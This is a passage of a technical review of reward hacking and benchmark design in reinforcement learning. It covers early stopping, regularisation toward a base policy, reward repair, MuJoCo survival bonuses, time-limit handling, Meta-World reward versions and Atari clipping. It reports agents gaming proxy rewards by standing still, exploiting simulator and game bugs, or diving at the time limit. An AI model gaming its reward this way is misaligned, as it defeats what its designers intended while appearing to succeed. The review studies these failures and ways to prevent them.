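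### Turning points and early stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why the true return often rises before it falls. For example, a robot might divide six hours between washing dishes, mopping and standing idle. The true reward is 3 per hour of washing dishes and 2 per hour of mopping. The proxy reward is 1 per hour of mopping and 0 per hour of washing dishes.

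| Stage | Dishes | Mopping | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| No idle time left | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Best for the proxy | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

A learner that follows steepest ascent always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. At first, it takes the extra mopping time equally from dishes and idling. Two more hours of mopping add 4 to the true return and one less hour of dishes subtracts 3, so the true return rises by 1. Once the idle time has run out, each extra hour of mopping replaces an hour of dishes and lowers the true return by 1.

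In general, the possible visit counts form a shape with flat faces. A learner that starts inside this shape moves straight in the direction of the proxy, which raises both returns if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the learner reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true return. It may turn many times before it reaches the best policy for the proxy. A turn is less likely to lower the true return when the angle between the rewards is smaller. Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, as STARC does.

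Their early-stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on this angle. Training stops at the first step for which

[J₁(next policy) − J₁(current policy)] / distance < sin θ × |R₁|

J₁ is the proxy return, the distance is between the two policies' visit counts, and |R₁| is the size of the proxy reward after the same removal. For the robot, |R₁| is 0.82 and the angle is about 79 degrees, so the threshold is 0.80. The proxy return rises by 0.82 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.71 on the second, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the robot when its idle time runs out, which is where the true return is highest on its path.

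The rule can also stop too early, because it must be safe for every true reward within the angle. If the true reward were 1 an hour for dishes and 2 for mopping, the same limit would stop the robot at a true return of 9, although continuing would have earned 12.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on random pairs of rewards in small environments, such as gridworlds with up to 14 × 14 cells. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of experiments. Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true return, depending on the environment. The 19.3 percent depends heavily on how they drew the rewards, so the loss from early stopping seems the more useful figure. That loss is large enough that early stopping makes sense mainly where a drop would be very harmful. A designer also has to estimate θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the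 estimate is too low.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. Average speed is a correlated proxy for short commutes, because the two go together in ordinary traffic. The correlation breaks down when cars stop indefinitely on slip roads, which human drivers hardly ever do.

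This definition is more practical than hackability. It excludes disagreements that never make the agent worse than the base policy, and it doesn't count an obviously unrelated reward as a proxy. However, a proxy can pass and still lead to a mediocre agent if the base policy was worse.

To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, a technique called regularisation. The agent maximises

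J(proxy) − λ√χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let μ(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) the base policy's share. Then χ² (chi-squared) is the sum of μ²/μ₀ over all states and actions, minus 1. It is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the agent often does something the base policy rarely does.

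They prove a lower limit on the change in true return:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true return must rise by at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true return might have fallen by as much as 0.25. The limit applies only if the agent does nothing that the base policy never does.

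The usual penalty in training language models from human feedback instead compares action probabilities, using KL divergence. In longer tasks, this can miss small changes whose effects add up. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also grows more slowly than √χ² as the agent's behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy. If an agent spends half its time on something the base policy does 1 percent of the time, √χ² is 4.9 and the KL divergence between their shares of time is 1.6. If the base policy does it 0.01 percent of the time, √χ² is 50 and the KL divergence is 3.9.

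The next table gives median true returns from five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. The gridworld is a tomato-watering task in which the proxy also rewards the robot for standing where all the tomatoes look watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
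| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks and beat the base policy each time. In the epidemic task, it gained much less than training on the true reward did, perhaps because much better policies were too far from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths in this table by true return, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't do. They report that the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes this less of a concern.

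### Repairing the proxy

Early stopping and regularisation leave the faulty reward in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead learns a correction and adds it to the proxy reward. The method trains an agent on the proxy reward and pairs its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, which need not be very good. A person says which episode in each pair is better. A neural network learns the correction from these answers, and the process repeats with a new agent trained on the corrected reward.

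Many corrections to the proxy reward would fit the same preferences. If a person prefers episode C to episode D, the correction could raise C's return or lower D's. The method favours lowering D's, on the assumption that reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too highly. It also discourages changes to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both biases weaken over time, so the method can still learn other kinds of correction.

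On a set of reward-hacking tasks that included those of Pan and colleagues, the method matched or beat alternatives such as learning a reward entirely from preferences, and needed far fewer comparisons. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences from the true reward with a standard model of noisy choice. People may make more systematic mistakes, especially if an exploit looks like success. The method also can't correct a bad behaviour until the agent exhibits it in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention concurrent work by Cao and colleagues (2025), who also learned an additive correction from preferences, for robotic manipulation.

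### Benchmark scores beyond the tested range

A higher score on a flawed reward can't show that an algorithm is better at the task, as with the boat race. If a benchmark reported the proxy return in the first example, an algorithm that finds D would score 10 and one that finds C would score 3. A traffic benchmark scored by average speed would rank agents that strand a car above those that let it merge.

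Checking the score against the task metric on existing agents helps only with agents that behave similarly. A new record may come from behaviour that nobody has checked, so researchers have to repeat the check on the new best agents. A higher score is still good evidence of progress if the two measures agree over the whole range that learners reach.

One of the *Riverraid* rewards came close to this. It rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from shooting enemies. But the game also awards points for passing checkpoints, and agents with larger networks flew better and survived much longer. Their true return therefore rose along with the proxy return, with no sign of a turning point at the network sizes that Pan and colleagues tried. The exceptions were agents that exploited a simulator bug to hold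 the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or reaching a checkpoint.

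## Survival bonuses and episode endings in locomotion benchmarks

The *Riverraid* agents that kept their plane motionless were earning a reward for survival. The most widely used simulated walking tasks also reward survival, and a robot can collect that reward without taking a step.

These tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They first appeared in 2016 in OpenAI's Gym, a library of environments. The Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. The foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them.

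### What standing still earns

Hopper is a simulated robot with a torso and a single leg, and its task is to hop forward. The documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, gives this reward for each step:

reward = 1 + speed − 0.001 × |a|²

The 1 is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. The speed is the torso's forward speed in metres per second. The last term is a control cost, where |a|² is the sum of the squares of three motor commands, each between −1 and 1. The episode ends early if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by about 11 degrees. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds of simulated time.

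A hopper that stands still for the whole episode earns 1,000 points, minus a control cost of at most 3. Researchers have used a score of 3,120 as the threshold for success, so standing still earns 32 percent of the required score. The other 2,120 points require an average speed of about 2.1 metres per second, which covers 17 metres over the episode.

The bonus is larger in Humanoid, a simulated body with two arms and two legs. According to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, each step earns 5 for staying up plus 1.25 times the forward speed, minus penalties for motor commands and contact forces. An episode again lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds. Standing still for a full episode therefore earns about 5,000, and walking at 1 metre per second adds only 1,250.

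Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, list several thresholds that researchers had used for Humanoid. With the weights in the current documentation, and ignoring costs, the scores require the following:

| Humanoid score | Where it comes from | Behaviour that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Threshold in an earlier paper | Standing still for half the episode |
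| 5,280 | Threshold in another earlier paper | Moving 3.4 metres in 15 seconds |
| 6,000 | Threshold that Mania and colleagues used | Moving 12 metres |
| 11,600 | Their best result | Moving 79 metres |

Mania and colleagues concluded that the two lower thresholds were not meaningful for locomotion. They also noted that a humanoid can score more than 5,000 by standing still and then falling forward at the very end.

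If two agents both stay up for the whole episode, the bonus adds the same amount to both scores, which doesn't change their order but makes percentage comparisons misleading. A humanoid that scores 6,000 is only 9 percent ahead of one that scores 5,500, although it moves twice as fast. If an agent falls, the order can also be wrong. A hopper that travels at 3 metres per second and falls after 200 steps covers 4.8 metres and earns 800, less than it would have earned by standing still.

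The bonus can reasonably be defended as a penalty for falling. Over n steps, a bonus of 1 has a discounted total of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which equals 100 − 100γⁿ at a discount factor γ of 0.99. The 100 is the same for every policy, and the 100γⁿ is what a penalty of 100, given one step after the last bonus, would subtract. Without a time limit, Hopper's bonus of 1 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 100 for falling, and Humanoid's bonus of 5 to a penalty of 500. Avoiding falls is part of Humanoid's stated goal, which is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. But the size of the penalty depends on the discount factor, so researchers who choose different discount factors also penalise falls differently.

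### Random search on the walking tasks

In 2018, Humanoid had a reputation as one of the hardest control problems that reinforcement learning could solve. Mania and colleagues trained a policy for it with a simple method and no neural network. The policy multiplied the robot's state measurements by a table of numbers to get the motor commands. The algorithm picked a random change to the table, ran one episode with the change added and another with it subtracted, and compared the two returns. It repeated this for many random changes, then adjusted the table towards those that gave higher returns.

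Their refinements to this method included putting all state measurements on a common scale and ignoring the least promising changes. The next table shows how many episodes the best version needed to reach each threshold, compared with the best of the natural-gradient and TRPO results from earlier papers.

| Task | Threshold | Random search | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 |
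| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 8,640 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 30,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 |

Random search lost some comparisons, such as HalfCheetah, where it scored 5,024 after 10 million steps while the SAC algorithm scored about 11,500. But random search's best Humanoid policy averaged 11,600, the highest score that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. The survival bonus can supply at most 5,000 of that, so the robot must have been running.

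To get these results, Mania and colleagues had to remove the survival bonus during training, though they restored it when scoring the trained policies. When training included the bonus, random search found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. A robot usually has to try moving and fall before it can run well, and each early fall forfeits the rest of the bonus. Mania and colleagues suggest that the bonus was meant to help policies that choose actions partly at random, which keep moving anyway.

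This complicates the comparison with other algorithms. The earlier results presumably came from agents trained with the standard reward, so random search had a training reward that suited it better. The other algorithms might have done better or worse without the bonus, but nobody tested them that way. The experiment is strong evidence that a high score on these tasks doesn't require a neural network, but weaker evidence that random search learns faster than the other methods.

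Mania and colleagues then repeated the training with 100 random seeds, which was practical because the method needs little computation. About 70 percent of the runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20 percent did. If each Walker2d run has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that three independent runs all succeed is 1 in 125. Yet the table above averages three runs per task, a common number at the time, and the researchers had tuned the hyperparameters on those same three seeds.

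Some of the slower runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. The reward depends on the body's speed in one direction, and its only term for posture is the height of the torso. These gaits may be good solutions if the task is to cover ground without falling. They are failures only if the designer wanted the humanoid to walk like a person, which the score doesn't measure.

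In the later conference paper, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht are more sceptical about their own success. They treat the results as a reason to distrust the usual evaluation methods, which made random search look better than the 100-seed test did. They also ask whether a fair count of training episodes should include those used for tuning. One refinement had made random search faster but added a hyperparameter, and the published counts left out the episodes used to tune it.

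### Errors corrected in version 5

In October 2024, the Farama Foundation announced version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks, which corrected two errors in the rewards. In earlier versions, the robot received the survival bonus on every step, even if it had just fallen. Humanoid's contact cost, which penalises hard impacts, was always zero in version 4.

The bonus error had little effect on scores under the default settings. The episode ends on the first step where the robot counts as fallen, so an agent could collect at most one undeserved bonus per episode, worth 1 point in Hopper and 5 in Humanoid. An agent that never fell gained nothing. The error can't explain a gap of hundreds of points between two published algorithms.

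The extra bonus on the step of the fall also barely changes the incentive to avoid falling. At γ = 0.99, it reduces Hopper's equivalent penalty for falling from 100 to 99. The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports that removing this bonus makes learning faster. This is possible because a learner has to discover from experience that falling is bad, and without the bonus the reward drops as soon as the robot falls. An untrained robot also falls sooner, so one step is a larger part of its episode.

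The missing contact cost matters more for comparisons between versions. A humanoid that behaves identically in both versions never scores lower in version 4 than in version 5, because version 4 subtracts nothing for impacts. Agents trained in version 4 also had no incentive to land softly. If every algorithm in a comparison used version 4, the comparison was fair, although it measured a slightly different task from the one the original reward defined. Humanoid scores from version 4 are not comparable with scores from version 5.

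Older results have a similar problem, because two papers could both report scores on "Humanoid-v2" and have used different rewards. In versions 2 and 3 of Humanoid and Ant, a four-legged robot, the contact forces were zero under MuJoCo 2.0. The bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* pointed out that the reward therefore differed between releases of the simulator. JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that 10 million steps of random actions produced no non-zero contact forces.

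Ant's contact forces also became optional, and off by default, in version 4. A user later objected, in a bug report that Lightrun reposted as *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, that the decision relied on a faulty experiment. The experiment compared agents that observed contact forces with agents that didn't, but the two groups also received different rewards, so it couldn't show whether the observations helped.

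The Farama Foundation now recommends version 5 and keeps version 4 for reproducing earlier work. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, another implementation, offers both and still accepts the old version 2 and 3 names for some tasks. The corrected and uncorrected rewards are therefore both in use, so a paper needs to state its task and simulator versions. The name Hopper can also refer to different environments, and *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares two of them.

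### Time limits that look like failures

A Hopper episode terminates when something in the task ends it, in this case a fall. It is truncated when it reaches the time limit, although the robot could have kept going. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a two-legged running robot, episodes end only by truncation.

The difference matters because many algorithms learn by estimating the value of each state. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

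target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. When the episode terminates, no more reward follows, so the target is just r.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common mistake of dropping the target's second term, the discounted value of the next state, after truncation as well as after termination. Suppose a hopper stands still and earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. If it could stand there forever, the value of standing would be 100. On an ordinary step, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. On the last step before the time limit, the faulty target is 1, even though the hopper is in the same position.

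The learner can't tell these situations apart, so it averages them. Its estimate settles at about 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps and about 67 with a limit of 200, so it underestimates what it would lose by falling. The problem grows as the agent improves, because early in training it falls long before the time limit, while a good agent reaches the limit in every episode.

Pardo and colleagues show how this changes behaviour in a gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and another worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and training episodes last at most three steps. They trained three versions of the same tabular learner:

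| Treatment of the time limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Truncation counts as termination | Heads for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Agent also observes the remaining time | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| Learner keeps bootstrapping after truncation | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit exists only to restart training from varied positions, the learner should bootstrap from the last state as though the episode had continued.

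The two treatments also lead to different behaviour in Hopper. In 300-step episodes, an agent that could observe the remaining time hopped efficiently, then threw itself forward at the end to gain distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". An agent trained without discounting that could not observe the time stayed in place and collected the survival bonus. With bootstrapping after truncation, an agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, more than two hours.

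The agent that dives gets a higher benchmark score, because only reward within the time limit counts and a fall on the last step loses almost none of it. Each metre is worth 125 points in Hopper, so a dive that gains half a metre adds about 62. This is a small part of a score of 3,120, but the benchmark is still rewarding behaviour that would be useless in a robot meant to keep going.

Errors in how an algorithm handles truncation can have a larger effect. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO trained with bootstrapping after truncation did much better on Hopper and Walker2d in evaluation episodes of up to a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later confirmed the benefit, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the time limit more often. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same algorithm because of this detail alone. Papers often don't document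 how they handle time limits, as *Learning to Locomote* notes, so it is hard to know how many published rankings were affected.

Gymnasium now signals termination and truncation separately. *Gymnasium* (2024) explains the difference with a race. If the episode terminates after a certain number of laps, the agent should aim to do as well as possible over exactly that distance, but if the episode is only truncated there, the agent should drive as if the race will continue. Separate signals make it easier to avoid confusing the two, but the learning algorithm still has to use the signals correctly.

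### Rewards whose sign decides how long an episode lasts

A reward that contains no information about the task can still affect how long an agent tries to keep an episode going. Ending an episode stops all further reward, so the value of ending it is effectively zero. The agent therefore does better by continuing if every step earns a positive reward, and by ending the episode as soon as possible if every step earns a negative one.

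Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the agent can't affect the length of the episode, as in Hungry-Thirsty, where every episode lasts 200 steps. Suppose a gridworld gives −1 per step and the goal is 30 steps away. This reward works as intended until the gridworld also has a pit next to the start that ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal then earns −30, while jumping into the pit earns −1.

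In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In the methods they studied, a neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is calculated from D, using a formula that varies between methods.

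| Reward | Possible sign | Value when D = 0.5 | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Positive | 0.69 | Prolongs the episode |
| log D | Negative | −0.69 | Ends the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | Often ends it early at the start of training |

The last formula can give positive or negative rewards. An untrained agent is easy to distinguish from an expert, so D is low at first and the rewards are mostly negative. The agent therefore learns to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the expert.

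Kostrikov and colleagues tested the first formula on Hopper with an untrained discriminator. It output 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and no information from the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A hopper that stands still for a full episode scores 1,000, so this agent had probably learned little more than to stay upright. An imitation method can therefore reach a third of the expert's score on Hopper without learning anything from the expert.

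The same formula can do harm when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The rewards for these two moves are about 0.30 and 0.48, and moving back from state 2 to state 1 earns roughly 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.77. Going back once before finishing gives

0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

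The agent does better by taking a detour that the expert never took. Hand-written progress bonuses cause the same pacing problem, but nobody wrote one here.

One solution is to add an artificial state after every termination and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, instead of assuming that the end of an episode is worth zero. The learned reward then favors finishing if the expert reaches this state quickly, and discourages it if the expert avoids the state, as a good hopper does. This was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block, or push it next to another one, as quickly as possible. With the positive reward alone, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly when the artificial state was added.

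This solution also depends on separating termination from truncation. The algorithm adds the artificial state only when the task itself has ended, because an expert hopper that is still upright at the time limit could have kept going.

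## Reward versions and score conventions that reorder algorithms

In Humanoid, the benchmark score is the return, so changing the reward changes the score directly. Other benchmarks report a task metric, such as success rate, but changing the reward can still shift their results because agents learn from the reward.

### Two rewards for Meta-World

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or carrying an object to a goal. Researchers use it to test whether one agent can learn many tasks. The score is the average success rate, usually over ten tasks or all 50.

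Meta-World's developers wrote the original reward, now called V1, for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, then adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. On some tasks, agents trained with the adapted rewards never reached a high success rate. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports that users raised these problems and the developers rewrote many of the rewards. It gives this as the reason its baseline results differ from those in the original Meta-World paper.

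The new V2 rewards also use a different scale. On the pick-and-place task, V1 rewards range from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards range from 0 to 10 on every task. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had been comparing results from the two versions as if they came from the same benchmark.

McLean and colleagues reran several methods with both rewards, including three that share a neural network between tasks in different ways: Soft Modularization (SM), PaCo and MOORE. They used ten random seeds for each result and summarised them with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the values and averages the rest. The published figures in the table come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE. All figures are success rates in percent.

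| Tasks | Method | As published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | SM | 71.8 (V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| 10 | PaCo | 85.4 (V2) | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| 10 | MOORE | 88.7 (V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| 50 | SM | 61.0 (V1) | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| 50 | PaCo | 57.3 (V2) | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| 50 | MOORE | 72.9 (V2) | 61.2 | 65.3 |

On ten tasks, the published order of MOORE, PaCo, SM came from comparing SM trained on the V1 reward with PaCo and MOORE trained on V2. When all three methods use the same reward, the order is SM, MOORE, PaCo with either version.

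On 50 tasks, MOORE scores 0.6 points above SM with V1 and 0.5 points below it with V2, differences too small to rank the two. McLean and colleagues also report 72.0 for MOORE with V2 in a separate replication check, which would put it clearly first.

### The reward's share of the difference

SM's results show the reward's effect most clearly, because its published score on ten tasks is within 0.4 points of the V1 rerun. Switching to the V2 reward raises the score by 13.5 points.

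The reward version can't explain why PaCo's published score of 85.4 is 11.8 points above the 73.6 that McLean and colleagues got when they reran it with the same reward. According to their replication check, PaCo's own paper reported only 71.6, close to the rerun. The 85.4 presumably reflects a different implementation or evaluation in the MOORE paper.

MOORE led SM by 16.9 points in the published results but trailed it by 1.7 in the V2 reruns, a swing of 18.6 points. Giving SM the newer reward accounts for 13.5 of those points. The other 5.1 come from differences between implementations or from chance.

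The very low V1 results for PaCo and MOORE call for caution because McLean and colleagues took each method's hyperparameters from its own paper, and both papers had used V2. The algorithms were therefore tuned to the V2 reward, which is the reverse of reward overfitting. PaCo might do much better than 26.2 if tuned for V1.

McLean and colleagues think the main advantage of V2 is that its rewards have similar scales across tasks. A shared network learns to estimate values by reducing its squared error. If one task's rewards are 100 times as large as another's, the same percentage error counts 10,000 times as much, so the network mostly learns the task with the larger rewards. They found that value estimates had much lower error with V2. But V2 also changed which behaviour earns reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scale from that of better-designed rewards.

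V2 may have its own bias toward PPO, because its developers kept adding terms to each reward until PPO learned the task well. They report that PPO reaches about 90 percent success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. However, the multi-task methods in the reruns are based on SAC, so the benefit of V2's rewards isn't limited to PPO.

The reward version made less difference in meta-learning, where an agent trains on some tasks and then must adapt quickly to new ones. McLean and colleagues tested two methods, MAML and RL², on five unfamiliar tasks after ten episodes of practice. MAML did about equally well with V1 and V2. RL² with V2 was statistically indistinguishable from MAML with either version, but RL² with V1 did much worse.

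Their explanation is that both methods, as implemented here, refit a simple linear value estimate to each new batch of data, and this estimate can easily fit large numbers. RL² also feeds the raw reward into its network, and V1's rewards are huge. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rescaling the input. Success rates were also modest throughout, which left less room for differences.

Meta-World now offers both versions of the reward as named options. McLean and colleagues also advise researchers to rerun older methods instead of copying numbers from papers. Doing so would have revealed much earlier that results from different versions were being mixed.

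### Two robots called Hopper

Meta-World's tasks stayed the same when its reward changed, but the versions of Hopper in Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used library, differ in more than reward. Unlike Gym's version, the Control Suite's has an extra joint in the torso, gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and never ends an episode early. A robot that falls in the Control Suite version receives no reward until it gets up or the 1,000 steps run out.

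In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton tested whether algorithms that do well on one of the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper also do well on the other. They trained three algorithms on both, with 30 random seeds each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the environment will do next. On the Gym version, the two model-based algorithms matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward.

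To test whether early termination explained the difference between the versions, Voelcker and colleagues also trained the algorithms on the Gym version with termination switched off. SAC and ALM earned about as much as before, so termination can't explain ALM's failure or SAC's trouble on the DeepMind version. MBPO did worse, so termination may be part of the explanation for its results.

Voelcker and colleagues note that another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so their results don't show that learning a model is a bad approach to it. All the algorithms they tested had first appeared in papers that used the Gym version, and they kept the published hyperparameters. Some moderate retuning didn't fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM. The study would be more balanced if it had also tested algorithms developed on the DeepMind version on Gym, but they avoided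 this because it could have required substantial code changes.

The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without any reward from the task. It practises a set of "skills" while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the robot's state which skill the agent is using. The agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator guesses correctly, so it learns skills that look different from each other. DIAYN's original paper reported a variety of dynamic movements on the Gym version. On the DeepMind version, each skill moved the robot into a different pose within the first 50 to 100 steps, and the robot almost always stayed there.

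A robot can satisfy DIAYN's objective by holding still in a different pose for each skill, because the skill is easy to identify from the pose. Ending the episode when the robot falls rules out many of these poses. The movements that made DIAYN look useful therefore depended partly on a termination rule that wasn't part of the algorithm. This evidence is qualitative, and the published pictures show 8 of the 20 skills from one run.

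Voelcker and colleagues argue that the differences between the two robots' joints and the agents' observations shouldn't matter so much, even though they might seem to make these results unsurprising. They tested whether the same algorithm could learn to hop on both robots, not whether a policy trained on one would work on the other. A researcher who reports success on Hopper usually wants readers to believe that the algorithm will work on similar problems.

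That answers the objection well for benchmarks, but it doesn't establish the cause. The body, the observations and the reward all changed together, and only termination was tested separately, so the Hopper results are weaker evidence about reward design than the Meta-World results.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

In work on Atari games, researchers often deliberately train agents on one reward and score them on another. The standard platform is the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which gives programs access to hundreds of games. The benchmark score is normally the number of points an agent earns in a game.

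Atari games use very different scoring scales. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in *Surround* and 89 million in *Video Pinball*. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the DQN algorithm, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 to make it easier to use one learning rate for all games. It did this only during training, and the agents' scores came from the unmodified games.

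This practice, called reward clipping, changes the agent's objective. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that a clipped agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much. For example, if an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* has time to eat either a ghost worth 1,600 points or two pellets worth 10 points each, its clipped reward is 1 for the ghost and 2 for the pellets.

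A clipped reward is a proxy reward, and in Atari it is often a good one. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the alternatives tested there, and explains that many Atari games suit an agent that collects as many rewards as it can, whatever their size. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that clipping can lead to poor policies in tasks that don't suit such an agent. An algorithm that relies on clipping may therefore look better on Atari than it would elsewhere.

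Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed replacing reward clipping with Pop-Art, which keeps the original rewards but rescales the network's prediction targets to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each time the scale changes, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. They report that overall performance was no worse than with clipping. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a later method that compresses large values instead, and says that this had become the usual choice for training on unclipped rewards.

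Most agents are trained to maximise a discounted return, while the benchmark scores them on total points without discounting. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends reporting the discount factors used for training and scoring, and using the same scoring discount factor for every algorithm in a comparison.

### Averages that hide individual games

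To combine games with such different scores, researchers usually convert each score to a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. They then report the mean or median over all the games, and this choice can change which algorithm ranks higher.

Suppose algorithm A scores 1 on each of four games and 40 on a fifth, while algorithm B scores 1.5 on the four and 10 on the fifth. A has the higher mean (8.8 versus 3.2), but B has the higher median (1.5 versus 1) and is better on four of the five games. An agent can get a score like 40 when a game lets a program with fast reactions keep scoring long after a person would have lost.

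The median, by contrast, can miss real progress on a game. *The Reactor* (2017) gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where scoring 2,500 points instead of zero is a real improvement but still below human level. The typical median is above human level, so this improvement doesn't change it. *The Reactor* therefore also ranks the algorithms on each game and averages the ranks.

The choice of games can change how algorithms rank, whatever formula is used to combine the scores. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, using the interquartile mean on several subsets of the Atari games, and found that their ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another. Readers can check for this if a paper reports the score for every game, but not if it reports only a few games or only an overall average.

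### A scoring bug in *Q\*bert*

In the game *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents on it and seven other games with a simple evolution strategy, without clipping the rewards. In each round, the program made 798 random variations of a neural network, played one episode with each and combined the best 50 into the next network.

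One agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before its time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happened and describe it as a bug in the game.

The trick didn't always work. The agent scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes, each of which began with a random number of idle steps. Its average score was 263,242, far from the scores in both the successful and the unsuccessful episodes.

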